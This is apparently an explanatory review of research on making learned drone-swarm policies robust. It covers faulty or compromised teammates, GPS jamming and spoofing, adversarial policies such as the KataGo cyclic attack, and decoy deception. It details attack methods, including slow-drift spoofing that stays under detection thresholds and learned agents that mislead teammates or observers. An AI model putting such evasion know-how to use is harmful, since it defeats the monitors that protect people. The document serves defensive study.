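In *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (2026), Mguni, Sun and colleagues prepare teams of agents for failures by concentrating failures in training where they do the most harm. They argue that assuming random or constant failures can make a team too cautious and inefficient. The training includes malfunctions as well as complete stops, because one agent that behaves unexpectedly can disrupt the plans of all the others.

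A drone that is destroyed while clearing the way for others contributes to rewards that the team earns later, but a training method may give it no credit for them. Lamenza and colleagues describe MA-POCA, a 2021 algorithm that assigns this credit. They found no sign that missing credit mattered in data collection, where drones failed at random regardless of what they did. It could matter much more in combat if some actions expose a drone to enemy fire.

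### Teammates that keep flying

Surviving drones can adjust to the loss of a teammate once they know about it. A Byzantine teammate is harder to deal with because it still appears to be doing its job. In the search example, a faulty drone could circle over the start of its strip. Its slot would contain an accurate position, so masking wouldn't remove it, and the other drones would leave the strip to it.

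The message checks described in the previous section don't solve this problem, because a drone can mislead its teammates through its movements alone. In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (2023), Li, Guo and colleagues trained one team member to do this. The attacker can't change its teammates' observations and doesn't know the values inside their networks. It learns by acting alongside their fixed policies in a simulator, and afterwards acts using only its own observations.

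During training, one network learns to predict how each teammate will respond to the attacker's actions, and a second learns which response from each teammate would do the team the most harm in the long run. The attacker earns a reward for harming the team and a bonus for steering its teammates towards those responses. The bonus counts only the attacker's influence on its teammates. If it also counted their influence on the attacker, the attacker could earn it by adapting to them, without changing what they do.

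The researchers tested the attack on ten small wheeled e-puck2 robots in an indoor arena. The robots had learned in simulation to gather in one place, and one of them was the attacker. Under four older attacks, the attacker moved away but the other nine gathered as usual. Under the new attack, one of the nine followed the attacker instead of joining the majority. Over ten runs of each attack, the new one kept the robots significantly further apart than any of the others. The effect can therefore carry over from simulation to physical robots, but the attack misled only one robot in a simple task, and the robots didn't fly.

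In simulation, the new attack did more damage than the other attacks tested in 10 of 12 tasks. In a StarCraft battle of ten units against eleven, the attacker drew some teammates off course, so the team reached the enemy in two groups and the first faced the whole enemy force alone. The team also spread its fire over many targets instead of destroying them one at a time.

This attack, like the learned message attacks, requires control of one drone and a copy of the swarm to practise on. Accidental faults require neither, but they are less likely to cause the most harmful behaviour.

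### Estimating who is faulty

A drone that never relies on its teammates protects itself from faulty ones but loses the benefits of teamwork. In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023), Li, Guo and colleagues instead have each agent estimate which teammates are faulty and adjust its behaviour as the evidence changes.

The estimate follows Bayes' rule. Suppose a drone starts with a 10 percent belief that a teammate is faulty. It then observes the teammate turn away from the target, which a healthy drone does 10 percent of the time in this situation and a faulty one 60 percent of the time. The new belief is

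$$\frac{0.1\times0.6}{0.1\times0.6+0.9\times0.1}=0.4$$

If the teammate does it again and the two observations are independent, the belief rises to 0.8. The drone can then stop relying on that teammate while still cooperating with the others.

In practice, an agent doesn't have these probabilities, so a network learns to estimate the belief from everything the agent has observed so far. During training, the simulator provides the correct answer by identifying the faulty agent. The policy receives the estimated belief as an input and trains against an attacker that learns to do as much damage as possible.

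The tests covered a simple two-player game, a food-gathering task and a StarCraft battle of four units against three, in which one of the four was faulty. The faulty agent followed a learned attack, acted at random or received misleading observations. The method's average score across these disruptions was 5.8 percent higher than the best alternative's in the simple game, 5.9 percent higher in food gathering and 25.5 percent higher in StarCraft. Under the strongest attacks, it did about as well as a version given the faulty agent's identity. Without faults, the method did about as well as ordinary MAPPO.

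The StarCraft battles show why the belief input helps. When the team used a policy trained with attackers but without the belief input, the faulty unit moved towards the enemy, and two damaged teammates retreated as if it were coming to cover them. Their retreat exposed another weak unit, which the enemy destroyed. With the belief input, healthy units shielded damaged ones and the team concentrated its fire.

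The method assumes that at most one agent is faulty and that it is the same agent throughout an episode. The proof that using beliefs does at least as well as ignoring them holds only as the number of steps grows without limit. In a short mission, a compromised drone could behave normally until the decisive moment, so its teammates would have no evidence against it before then. The tests involved no physical robots.

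### Why a clean record isn't enough

*Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (Sun and Wang, 2026) proves a limit on what a team can learn from its past missions. In the paper's model, a central controller assigns an action to every agent. A fixed set of agents is compromised, and these agents can replace their own actions after learning the plan. The controller observes the situation and the reward but not what each agent actually did.

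Suppose a swarm can approach a target from the left or the right, and a compromised drone can ruin any approach from one side but none from the other. If the drone has never used this ability, every past mission succeeded, and the records are identical whichever side is safe, so the swarm can't work out which side that is, however many missions it flies.

If a successful mission earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, the best choice in each world guarantees a reward of 1. Any method that relies on these records earns at least 0.5 less than that per mission, on average, in one of the two worlds. Sun and Wang also give a learning method for the case where compromised agents always do as much damage as they can. The damage then shows what the agents are capable of, so the method's average shortfall shrinks towards zero over many missions. The method relies on a planning step for which they give no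 efficient algorithm.

The model is simpler than a swarm in which each drone decides for itself, and the paper proves a result about the worst case but doesn't measure how often it occurs. The paper also shows that if compromised drones have to commit to their actions before they learn what the others will do, the team can sometimes improve its guaranteed result by choosing its plan at random.

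## What happens when satellite navigation is jammed or spoofed?

A drone can send false data to the rest of its swarm even when it is working properly and under its owner's control. Most drones get their position from a satellite receiver, and many swarms share these positions by radio. An enemy who interferes with one receiver can therefore feed false positions to the policies of several drones.

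### Why satellite signals are easy to overpower

Navigation satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres above the ground, and their signals arrive with a power of roughly 10⁻¹⁶ watts. If the 10-watt jammer from the earlier example transmits on the GPS frequency, a simple antenna 2 kilometres away picks up about four million times as much power from the jammer as from a satellite. At 20 kilometres, the ratio is still 40,000. Because each satellite repeats a known code, receivers can find a signal that is weaker than the interference, but only up to a point. Drones can restore a jammed radio link by flying closer together, but this doesn't strengthen the signals they receive from satellites.

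A spoofer needs much less power than a jammer, because its signal only has to be stronger than the genuine one. Civilian signals carry no proof of their source, and researchers have captured and steered a flying aircraft with false signals in field tests (Park and Yoo, 2026, *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms*). But spoofing succeeds only 5 to 40 percent of the time in the field, according to figures cited in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance* (Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues, 2026). Full control is harder still, because the spoofer has to adjust its signal continuously to the drone's movements (Ranganathan, Belfki and Closas, *Breaking the Formation*).

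### Losing a position and receiving a false one

When jamming blocks the satellite signals, the receiver reports that it has no position. The drone's *state estimator*, software that combines sensor readings into one estimate of position and speed, can then rely on other sensors and record the growing uncertainty in its estimate.

The usual fallback is *inertial navigation*, which starts from the last known position and adds up the measured accelerations and rotations. Small errors grow quickly. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared produces a position error of $\tfrac{1}{2}\times0.01\times t^2$ metres after $t$ seconds, or half a metre after 10 seconds and 18 metres after a minute.

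Losing the GPS signal can be enough to bring drones down. *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2026) cites a 2018 *South China Morning Post* report that GPS jamming made 46 drones fall during a show in Hong Kong.

A spoofed receiver reports a false position with no sign of error. State estimators provide some protection by predicting each new position from the drone's motion and rejecting satellite positions too far from the prediction. This check catches sudden jumps, but a false position that drifts slowly can stay within the limit at every step.

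Park and Yoo spoofed the satellite navigation of a simulated drone running ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot. As the false position drifted, the control software corrected for an error that didn't exist, and the drone moved 5.6 metres in the opposite direction while its reported position stayed on target. The built-in alarms went off only when the spoofing stopped abruptly and the position jumped back.

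### Five drones in a row

Suppose five drones hover in a row from west to east, 10 metres apart, and each holds its place using its satellite position. The table shows their true positions, in metres from the planned western end, after they respond to a false offset of 8 metres to the east.

| Spoofed drones | A | B | C | D | E | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 10 |
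| All five | −8 | 2 | 12 | 22 | 32 | 10 |
| Only C | 0 | 10 | 12 | 30 | 40 | 2 |

When all five receivers have the same offset, the whole row moves 8 metres west. The formation holds and no drones collide, but the swarm searches the wrong strip of ground. When only C's receiver is wrong, C ends up 2 metres from B, and a gust could push them together.

In all three rows, the drones report positions of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40. Every policy therefore receives the same inputs as in a perfect flight, and nothing in those inputs would make B move away from C.

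This assumes that the offset grows slowly enough for C to correct for it as it grows. If the offset appears all at once and C's estimator accepts it, C first reports a position of 28, only 2 metres from D. D may then swerve towards E to avoid a drone that is really 10 metres away. Spoofing C can therefore make D and E collide, even though their own receivers are working correctly.

### Why practice with noise isn't enough

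Developers often add random errors to the sensor readings during training. These errors usually have a mean of zero, so they point in every direction equally often and cancel out over time. A spoofer's offset keeps pointing in the same direction. If a drone at position $x$ averages $n$ readings with independent random errors of variance $\sigma^2$ and a constant offset $b$, the expected squared error of the average $\bar z$ is

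$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\bar z-x)^2\right]=b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

Averaging 25 readings reduces a typical random error of 1.5 metres to 0.3 metres, but leaves a constant offset of 8 metres unchanged. Training with random noise rewards a policy for smoothing its inputs, which reduces only the random error. The policy also gets almost no practice with persistent errors, since the chance that 20 independent errors in a row all point east rather than west is about one in a million.

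Training with constant offsets helps only if the policy can detect them. In the five-drone example, the policy's inputs are identical with and without spoofing, so training could not make it respond differently. It needs further information, such as a camera image, a measured distance to a teammate, or a record of how its position and speed readings began to disagree.

### Learning to infer an attack

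Dash, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *ARMOR*, trained a policy to use that kind of record. They worked with a single simulated quadcopter and trained it in two stages:

1. A *teacher* network receives the drone's sensor readings along with facts that only the simulator can provide, including which sensor is under attack, the size of the false offset and the length of the attack. It condenses all this into a short list of numbers, and the flight policy learns to fly from that list.
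2. A *student* network receives only the last 200 steps of sensor-based readings. It learns to produce the same list as the teacher and to make the policy choose the same actions.

In use, the student replaces the teacher and the policy stays the same. Dash and colleagues compared ARMOR with RARL, which trains a policy against a learning opponent, and with HRP, which switches between a learned policy and a conventional controller. In the gradual attacks, the false offset grew steadily or in small steps. A mission counted as a success if the drone finished within 5 metres of its goal.

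| Method | Success, GPS spoofing | Crashes, GPS spoofing | Success, gradual spoofing | Crashes, gradual spoofing | Average position error, gradual spoofing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARMOR | 87% | 0% | 80.7% | 0% | 3.2 m |
| RARL | 82% | 0% | 63.2% | 18.4% | 7.4 m |
| HRP | 40% | 50% | 58.5% | 22.0% | 9.1 m |

ARMOR's advantage over RARL was small in the main GPS test, much larger against gradual spoofing, and largest against unfamiliar attacks. After training only with attacks on the gyroscope, which measures rotation, ARMOR succeeded in 70 percent of missions under GPS spoofing, compared with 5 percent for RARL.

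Gradual spoofing still raised ARMOR's average position error from 0.1 to 3.2 metres. An error of that size may be acceptable for a drone flying alone, but two neighbours in the five-drone row could each be within 5 metres of their goals and still collide.

The student's limited history is another weakness. While a false offset grows, the position changes in a way that the measured speed doesn't explain. If the offset then stays constant for more than 200 steps, the student's input no longer contains this mismatch. None of its remaining inputs gives an independent horizontal position, so it can't distinguish the false position from a true one.

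### Switching between policies

A drone could also carry several policies and switch between them. Panda and Guo (2025), in *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*, tested this with one simulated drone that had to avoid moving obstacles. They trained an ordinary policy and four robust ones. While each robust policy trained, an opponent controlled 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent of every action.

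The switching method, *discounted Thompson sampling*, keeps a record of how well each policy has worked. It draws a random estimate from each record and uses the policy with the highest draw, so policies with little evidence are still tried sometimes. Older results count for less, so the choice can change as the attack changes. A policy scores well if an attack causes little change in the critic's value estimates. Measuring that change requires both the true and the false observation, so the method has to learn in a simulator which policies work best.

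In the spoofing test, the switching method earned higher rewards than the ordinary policy and policies from other robust training methods, which overcorrected for the false positions. The false offset was one-sided, as in real spoofing, but it was only 0.04 to 0.06 units on a route of about 13 units, and the drone had a safety radius of 1.5 units. The result is therefore weak evidence of how the method would handle offsets large enough to cause a collision.

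A later study by the same group shows that some kinds of robust training can make a policy worse. In *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025) exposed a robust policy to increasingly strong false observations. At each stage, they kept the pattern of the critic's prediction errors close to that of the previous stage. Under fixed spoofing that was not part of its training, the policy completed 99 to 100 percent of its missions. The best of the other robust policies completed only 20 to 24 percent, fewer than a policy with no robust training.

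### When every shared position may be wrong

ARMOR and the switching method each controlled one drone. Zongo and colleagues studied many delivery drones that use the same learned policy and broadcast their GPS positions. The drones follow fixed routes that cross and merge. Every second, each drone slows down, speeds up or keeps its speed. The policy's inputs describe the drone's own motion and up to five neighbours within 500 metres.

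With probability $R$ at each step, an attacker alters a drone's whole observation, including the data about its neighbours. The altered observation is

$$\tilde S=S-\kappa\odot\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla V(S)\big)$$

where $S$ is the true observation and $\kappa$ lists the largest allowed change to each input, such as 60 metres for a position coordinate. The gradient $\nabla V(S)$ shows how the critic's estimate of future reward responds to each input. The attacker therefore changes every input by the maximum amount in whichever direction makes the situation look worst to the critic.

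The policy was trained first with accurate data and then with attacks that altered its observations. The second stage rewarded it for making the same decisions whether its observations were true or altered, and for staying close to its original behaviour when the data were accurate. Both rewards were necessary. Without the reward for staying close to its original behaviour, near-collisions were common even with accurate data.

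Zongo and colleagues counted how often two drones came within 100 metres of each other. These encounters stayed near zero until the attacker altered about 25 percent of observations under the ordinary policy, or about 35 percent under the robust one. When 95 percent were altered, the ordinary policy had about 18 encounters per simulated episode and the robust one about 5.

The simulated attacker decides independently at each step whether to strike, so long runs of false data are rare at moderate attack rates, as with independent message loss. A real spoofer, however, can keep feeding a drone a false position for minutes. Zongo and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't cover such attacks and expect the robust policy's advantage to shrink as attacks become more persistent.

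### Rule-based swarms have the same weakness

Hand-written rules do not protect a swarm against false shared positions. *SwarmFuzz* (Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman, 2023) presents a tool that searches simulated missions for cases in which spoofing one drone disrupts the others. In one example, five drones approach an obstacle, and drone 5 is about to pass it on the right. False signals make drone 4 move away to the right. The rule that holds the formation together pulls drone 5 after drone 4 and outweighs the rule for avoiding the obstacle, so drone 5 hits it.

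The 2026 version of the tool compares how a drone passes an obstacle with no spoofing and with spoofing throughout the mission. If the drone passes on opposite sides in the two cases, spoofing for some duration in between probably causes a collision, and the tool searches for that duration by repeatedly halving the range. Yao and colleagues tested two well-known sets of flocking rules. The table shows the percentage of missions in which the tool found at least one attack that disrupted the swarm, usually by causing a collision. Each figure comes from 100 missions.

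| Rules | False offset | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek | 5 m | 28 | 42 | 83 |
| Vicsek | 10 m | 49 | 65 | 94 |
| Olfati-Saber | 5 m | 61 | 87 | 97 |
| Olfati-Saber | 10 m | 75 | 99 | 100 |

Larger swarms were more vulnerable because they were denser. Under the Vicsek rules, which prioritise the formation, drones collided with the obstacle. Under the Olfati-Saber rules, which prioritise avoiding collisions, drones still collided with one another, for example when one stopped in front of an obstacle and another ran into it. Many defences for single drones ignore spoofing offsets below 10 metres, because ordinary GPS errors can be as large.

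With five drones, a 10-metre spoofing offset and the Vicsek rules, the original tool found a collision in 49 percent of missions, compared with 8 percent for a search that chose drones and timings at random. These percentages don't predict how often a real attack would succeed, because the tool could replay each mission until it found the right drone and timing, and the simulations had no wind or sensor noise.

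Spoofing can also waste a swarm's time and energy. Ranganathan and colleagues simulated drones that divide an area among themselves, with each drone repeatedly flying to the centre of the part closest to it. From some starting positions, spoofing one drone for a single round more than tripled the time the swarm needed to settle. In the worst cases, the swarm flew about five times the normal distance. When the false position was close to the true one, the distance at most doubled.

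### Detecting a shift of the whole swarm

Drones can detect a single spoofed teammate by measuring their distances from one another, for example by timing radio pulses. In the five-drone example, B would measure 2 metres to C, although their reported positions are 10 metres apart. *Secure UAV Swarms in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026) proposes reconstructing each drone's position from the geometry of the swarm and combining the result with its GPS position.

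A check that compares reported positions with measured distances cannot detect an offset shared by all receivers. Adding the same offset $c$ to two positions leaves the distance between them unchanged: $\lVert(x_i+c)-(x_j+c)\rVert=\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert$. Park and Yoo confirmed this with a published detector of this type. It flagged 1.7 percent of simulated attacks, although its alarm threshold allowed false alarms in 5 percent of normal flights.

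Producing exactly the same offset at every receiver is difficult. According to an analysis that Park and Yoo cite, a single transmitter can do it for at most nine receivers. To spoof a larger swarm, an attacker would need several coordinated transmitters. Otherwise the formation would distort and reveal the attack.

Each drone can also look for small, persistent disagreements between its satellite receiver and its motion sensors. Park and Yoo built a monitor to do this, and it detected all 20 simulated attacks at each drift speed from 2 to 20 centimetres a second, but only one in ten at half a centimetre a second. After an alarm, the drones can stop relying on GPS, but they still need another way to find their true position.

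### Navigating without satellites

Inertial sensors work for a short time without an outside signal, and a downward-facing camera can slow the growth of their error by measuring speed over the ground. A speed error of 0.1 metres a second adds up to 6 metres in a minute, compared with 18 metres for the accelerometer in the earlier example. The camera needs light and visible texture, so it can fail in darkness, in fog or over smooth water. *Terrain navigation* compares the measured height of the ground with a stored map, which gives an absolute position, but flat land and open water have no pattern to match.

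A drone can also work out its position by using a camera to recognise landmarks at known locations. In Park and Yoo's simulated tests, the position was accurate to about 6 centimetres where the camera could see all the landmarks, but that area extended only about 4 metres. Beyond it, the landmarks left the image and the error rose sharply.

Not every drone needs such a camera. Park and Yoo combine landmark positions from a few drones, called *anchors*, with measured distances between all the drones:

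1. The measured distances determine the shape of the swarm, but not where it is or which way it faces.
2. The software moves and turns this shape until it fits the positions of the anchors.
3. Each drone's place in the fitted shape gives its true position, even if it has no camera of its own.

One anchor is enough to detect that the whole swarm has shifted. Two determine its orientation, and a third that isn't in line with them rules out a mirror image. In a simulation with eight drones and four anchors, GPS spoofing caused an error of 10.1 metres, and the method located the drones without anchors to within 0.39 metres. In a separate test with simulated camera images, it reduced a GPS error of 3.2 metres to 7 centimetres.

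The method fails when half the anchors are false. The error was 0.31 metres with a quarter of the anchors false and 2.27 metres with half. Accuracy also depends on having enough anchors for the size of the swarm. With only three anchors, the error for distant drones grew from 14.5 metres in a swarm of 16 to 37.2 metres in a swarm of 128.

An honest anchor can drift too, for example because its camera is slightly misaligned, and this limits how slow an attack the swarm can detect. Suppose an anchor drifts at up to $\gamma$ centimetres a second during a flight of length $T$, and spoofing starts at time $t_s$. The alarm threshold has to allow for a normal drift of $\gamma T$. In the worst case, the anchor drifts in the same direction as the false position and hides another $\gamma T$ of the attack. The slowest detectable attack is therefore

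$$v^*=\frac{2\gamma}{1-t_s/T}+v_{\text{noise}}$$

where $v_{\text{noise}}$ accounts for random errors in the anchor's position. In Park and Yoo's simulations of 80-second flights, with spoofing from the 20th second, this came to about $2.66\gamma+1.3$ centimetres a second. If the anchor drifts at 1 centimetre a second, an attacker can move the swarm at almost 4 centimetres a second without triggering the alarm, or about 2.4 metres by the end of the flight. Checking for a sudden change in the drift can expose slower attacks, but not one that starts together with the anchor's own drift.

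All these position measurements are simulated. When Park and Yoo added distance errors recorded with real radios, the method's error rose only from 0.34 to 0.39 metres. In all the simulations, though, the distance measurements and the links that share them keep working. An enemy who jammed the drones' radios while spoofing GPS would leave each drone with only its own sensors.

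## What happens when the opponent behaves in ways not seen in training?

An opponent can mislead a policy without interfering with the drone's radio or satellite receiver. The policy responds to the movements of other aircraft, so the opponent can provoke a bad response by flying in a way that training never covered.

### Training opponents are a narrow sample

Developers usually train a policy against a *scripted opponent*, which follows fixed rules, or through *self-play*, in which the policy trains against copies of itself or against an opponent that learns at the same time. A scripted opponent's rules limit the behaviour the policy trains against. In *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025), a study of a learned defence against swarms, the attacking drones always start in the same strip at one edge of the area. The tests vary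 the attacks only within that limit, so they can't show how the defence would handle an attack from the other side.

Self-play produces more varied behaviour, but it can still leave out very simple behaviour. In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, Gavin, Lacroix and Bronz (2026) trained two simulated drones against each other, one carrying a net and the other trying to escape it. They then tested the learned pursuer and two hand-written ones in a large arena. The table shows the percentage of 10,000 attempts in which the pursuer caught its target within ten seconds.

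| Pursuer | Hovering target | Target that follows a simple avoidance rule | Learned evader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flies straight at the target | 100 | 15.9 | 24.6 |
| Missile-style guidance rule | 97.5 | 68.8 | 49.2 |
| Learned | 20.7 | 34.0 | 66.5 |

The learned pursuer was the best at catching the evader it had trained with, but it caught a hovering drone in only a fifth of attempts. It ran out of time in 74 percent of these attempts and seldom crashed. Gavin and colleagues suggest that the evader never stayed still in training, so the pursuer learned to act as if its target would suddenly escape. A pursuer trained in a much smaller arena, where the walls restricted the evader's movements, caught the hovering drone in 90.7 percent of attempts there.

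Training rules can also exclude tactics that a real enemy would use. In this game, the pursuer loses points for leaving the arena, so the evader quickly learns to fly close to the walls. The researchers therefore penalised the evader for flying there. They also gave neither drone a reward for making the other crash. Both choices keep the training focused on pursuit, but a real enemy would willingly hide among obstacles or cause a crash.

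### Measuring exploitability

An *adversarial policy* is an opponent's policy trained to exploit one particular victim policy. To find one, researchers freeze the victim, so that it no longer learns, and train a new opponent against it. The victim's *exploitability* is the amount by which the best possible opponent beats the score it would get against perfect play:

$$\text{Exploit}(\pi_v)=\max_{\pi_a} J_a(\pi_a,\pi_v)-v^*$$

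Here $J_a$ is the opponent's expected score when its policy $\pi_a$ plays against the victim's policy $\pi_v$, and $v^*$ is the opponent's expected score if both sides play perfectly. The formula applies to games in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

Suppose a drone guards two gates but can cover only one at a time, and an attacker gets through by picking the other. A guard that covers each gate half the time stops half of all attacks, whatever the attacker does, and no guard can guarantee more. A guard that covers the left gate 70 percent of the time also stops half of the attackers who choose a gate at random, so a test against random attackers reveals no weakness. But an attacker trained against this guard learns to go right every time and gets through in 70 percent of attempts. The guard's exploitability is the difference between this success rate and the 50 percent that the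 best guard would allow, or 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2.

Freezing the victim's policy makes the attacker's task easier because the victim becomes a fixed part of the environment. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025), which used this method to evaluate a program that plays the bluffing game liar's poker, notes that a small network is enough for the attacker.

Researchers can't test a complicated policy against every possible opponent, so they use the best one they can train, which gives only a lower bound on exploitability. If the attacker in the example had learned to go right only 80 percent of the time, it would get through in 62 percent of attempts, and the measured exploitability would be 0.12 instead of 0.2. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) tightens the bound by training three opponents with different methods and using the best result. Even so, a low score may reflect a poorly trained attacker rather than a strong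 victim.

### The fighter that never stood up

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained adversaries to beat simulated robots whose policies had learned through self-play for at least 680 million time steps. Each adversary trained for 20 million time steps. It could play against its victim as often as it needed but had no access to the values inside the victim's network.

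In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker. An ordinary blocker won 47 percent of the time, while the adversarial blocker won 86 percent without ever standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without any contact.

The researchers then blinded the runner to the blocker's position by replacing it in the runner's inputs with a fixed, typical value. The blinded runner beat the adversary 99 percent of the time, although it did worse than before against the ordinary blocker. The adversary had therefore won by manipulating what the runner observed. Blockers that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 percent of the time, so strange behaviour alone was not enough to beat the runner. In a penalty shoot-out, however, such opponents won 30 to 50 percent of the time, so some policies fail even against behaviour that nobody has optimised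 to defeat them.

In a wrestling game, the attack was much more successful against human-shaped robots, which had 24 inputs describing the opponent's body, than against four-legged robots, which had 15. A swarm policy that tracks the movements of many enemy drones may therefore give the enemy more inputs to manipulate. This evidence is weak, though, because four-legged robots are also harder to topple.

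Gleave and colleagues trained the runner further against the adversary, which cut the adversary's win rate to about 10 percent. They then trained a new adversary against the retrained runner, and it won at least as often as the first had before the retraining. This time the adversary lay on the ground and tripped the runner.

### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

These simulated fighters were less capable than humans, so more skilful policies might have resisted attack. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. Their attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read its internal values.

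The first adversary needed 0.13 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without *search*, which means exploring possible continuations before each move. A hand-written rule against early passing stopped this attack.

A second adversary, trained with 14 percent as much computing as KataGo, exploited a more serious flaw. It got KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones, then captured the whole group. This *cyclic attack* won 97.3 percent of games when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, a superhuman setting, and 72 percent of 50 games when it used 10 million. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The adversary itself lost to human amateurs.

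Ring-shaped groups were probably too rare in self-play for KataGo to learn to judge them, according to a comment on the forum post *Go has been un-solved*. KataGo's training was changed so that a few tenths of a percent of its practice games started from such positions. Within two months, its judgement of many of them had changed greatly.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined this defence and two others. One alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of network with a *transformer*, a different design. The first two defences stopped the original cyclic attack, but new adversaries defeated all three:

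| Defended program | New attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on cyclic positions, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65 |
| Trained on cyclic positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack, in which the program gives away two stones | 512 | 91 |
| Trained on cyclic positions, May 2024 | Cyclic attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Adversary from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42 |
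| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained adversary | 512 | 81 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained adversary | 4,096 | 4 |
| Transformer network | Retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78 |

The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, the newly trained adversary won often at 512 search steps, but its win rate levelled off at 4 percent at 4,096. Learning to resist known attacks also took little computing compared with finding them, which took 18 times as much over the nine rounds. However, each defence worked against the known attacks but failed against variations that human players would find no harder to handle.

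Search is less likely to protect a drone, because most of the drone policies described so far choose each action directly, without exploring what might follow. KataGo lost all 1,000 test games to the cyclic attack when it played without search.

### Teams, drones and decoys

The same kind of attack works on cooperating teams. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the attacker controls agents that belong to neither side. In a StarCraft battle of six units against eight, the attack reduced the learned team's win rate from 95 percent to zero. After retraining, the team won 80 percent of battles under attack but only 35 percent of battles without an attack.

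Drone researchers have responded mainly by training against a wider range of opponents. Gavin and Bronz (2026), in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a team of pursuers against a growing collection of frozen evaders. Half the games used the latest evader. For the other half, the software chose each evader with a probability proportional to $(1-\rho)^2$, where $\rho$ is the pursuers' score against it, from 0 to 1. An evader against which they scored 0.4 was 36 times as likely to be chosen as one against which they scored 0.9. Gavin and Bronz report that this made the policies more robust to different opponents.

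In *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games*, Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues (2025) used a similar method for one pursuer and one evader. Training against the whole collection of opponents gave better average results than training against only the latest one. They also flew the policies on two real 40-gram quadrotors, in 42 flights against hand-written controllers, learned policies and a manually controlled drone. These flights show that learned pursuit and evasion can carry over to real aircraft.

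Scripted opponents have exploitable habits too. In *AgilePE* (2026), an evader trained through self-play dashed behind a scripted pursuer, slowed down while the pursuer turned, and then circled just outside its field of view.

A policy that does well against a varied collection of opponents may still be vulnerable to one trained specifically to beat it. *UC-PSRO* trained a new opponent against a frozen policy for 25 simulated drones and measured almost no gain, but the opponent received only 80 training updates. Looking for weaknesses may also be possible with less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches, without training an opponent, for situations in which a multi-agent policy fails.

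Decoys give an enemy another way to create unfamiliar situations. *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) simulated groups in which some agents had a real task and others served only to mislead. An observer used learning algorithms to infer from recorded movements which agent mattered most. It identified that agent when the group didn't try to deceive it, but on average picked a decoy once the group gave deception enough weight. The study didn't test a swarm policy that had to choose targets. A swarm could also use decoys to make its own behaviour harder to learn.

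### Could an enemy find such a weakness in combat?

The attackers in these experiments had advantages that an enemy may lack. They could play millions of moves against the victim, the simulator reported every result correctly, and they lost nothing when an attempt failed. In combat, an enemy may meet a swarm only a few dozen times and not know why a drone missed its target.

When feedback is noisy, small weaknesses are much harder to detect than large ones. Suppose drones normally miss 20 percent of the time and a new tactic raises this to 40 percent. By the usual statistical standards, an enemy would need about 80 encounters with the tactic and 80 without it to have a good chance of confirming the effect. If the tactic raised misses to 90 percent, fewer than ten encounters of each kind would be enough. The enemy must first think of the tactic, though, and the runner's resistance to random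 movements suggests that some weaknesses are hard to find by accident. Others require no search, since a target could have escaped the learned pursuer in the large arena nearly four times out of five by hovering.

An enemy who recovers the policy network from a crashed drone can also search for a tactic that defeats it in a laboratory. Gleave and colleagues needed only the victim's responses, so the enemy wouldn't have to interpret the network's internal values. The enemy would, however, need a simulator realistic enough for the tactic to work outside it. There is some reason to think this is possible, because Gavin and colleagues' pursuer, trained only in simulation, flew on a real quadrotor and caught a simulated evader seven times in 28 seconds.

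Once researchers have found a weakness, people may be able to exploit it without a computer's help. One of Wang's co-authors, a Go expert, learned the cyclic attack by studying the adversarial program's games, then won more than 90 percent of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. A drone tactic might be as easy to learn if it is a simple manoeuvre, but not if it depends on split-second timing.

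Finding a weakness in a drone's policy is more valuable to an enemy when the drones are identical, because they all share it. Suppose an enemy has a 5 percent chance of finding a decisive weakness in any given policy. If the whole fleet uses one policy, there is a 5 percent chance that every drone is vulnerable. If ten equal groups use different policies with unrelated weaknesses, the average share of vulnerable drones is still 5 percent, but the chance that at least half the fleet is vulnerable falls to about 1 in 16,000.

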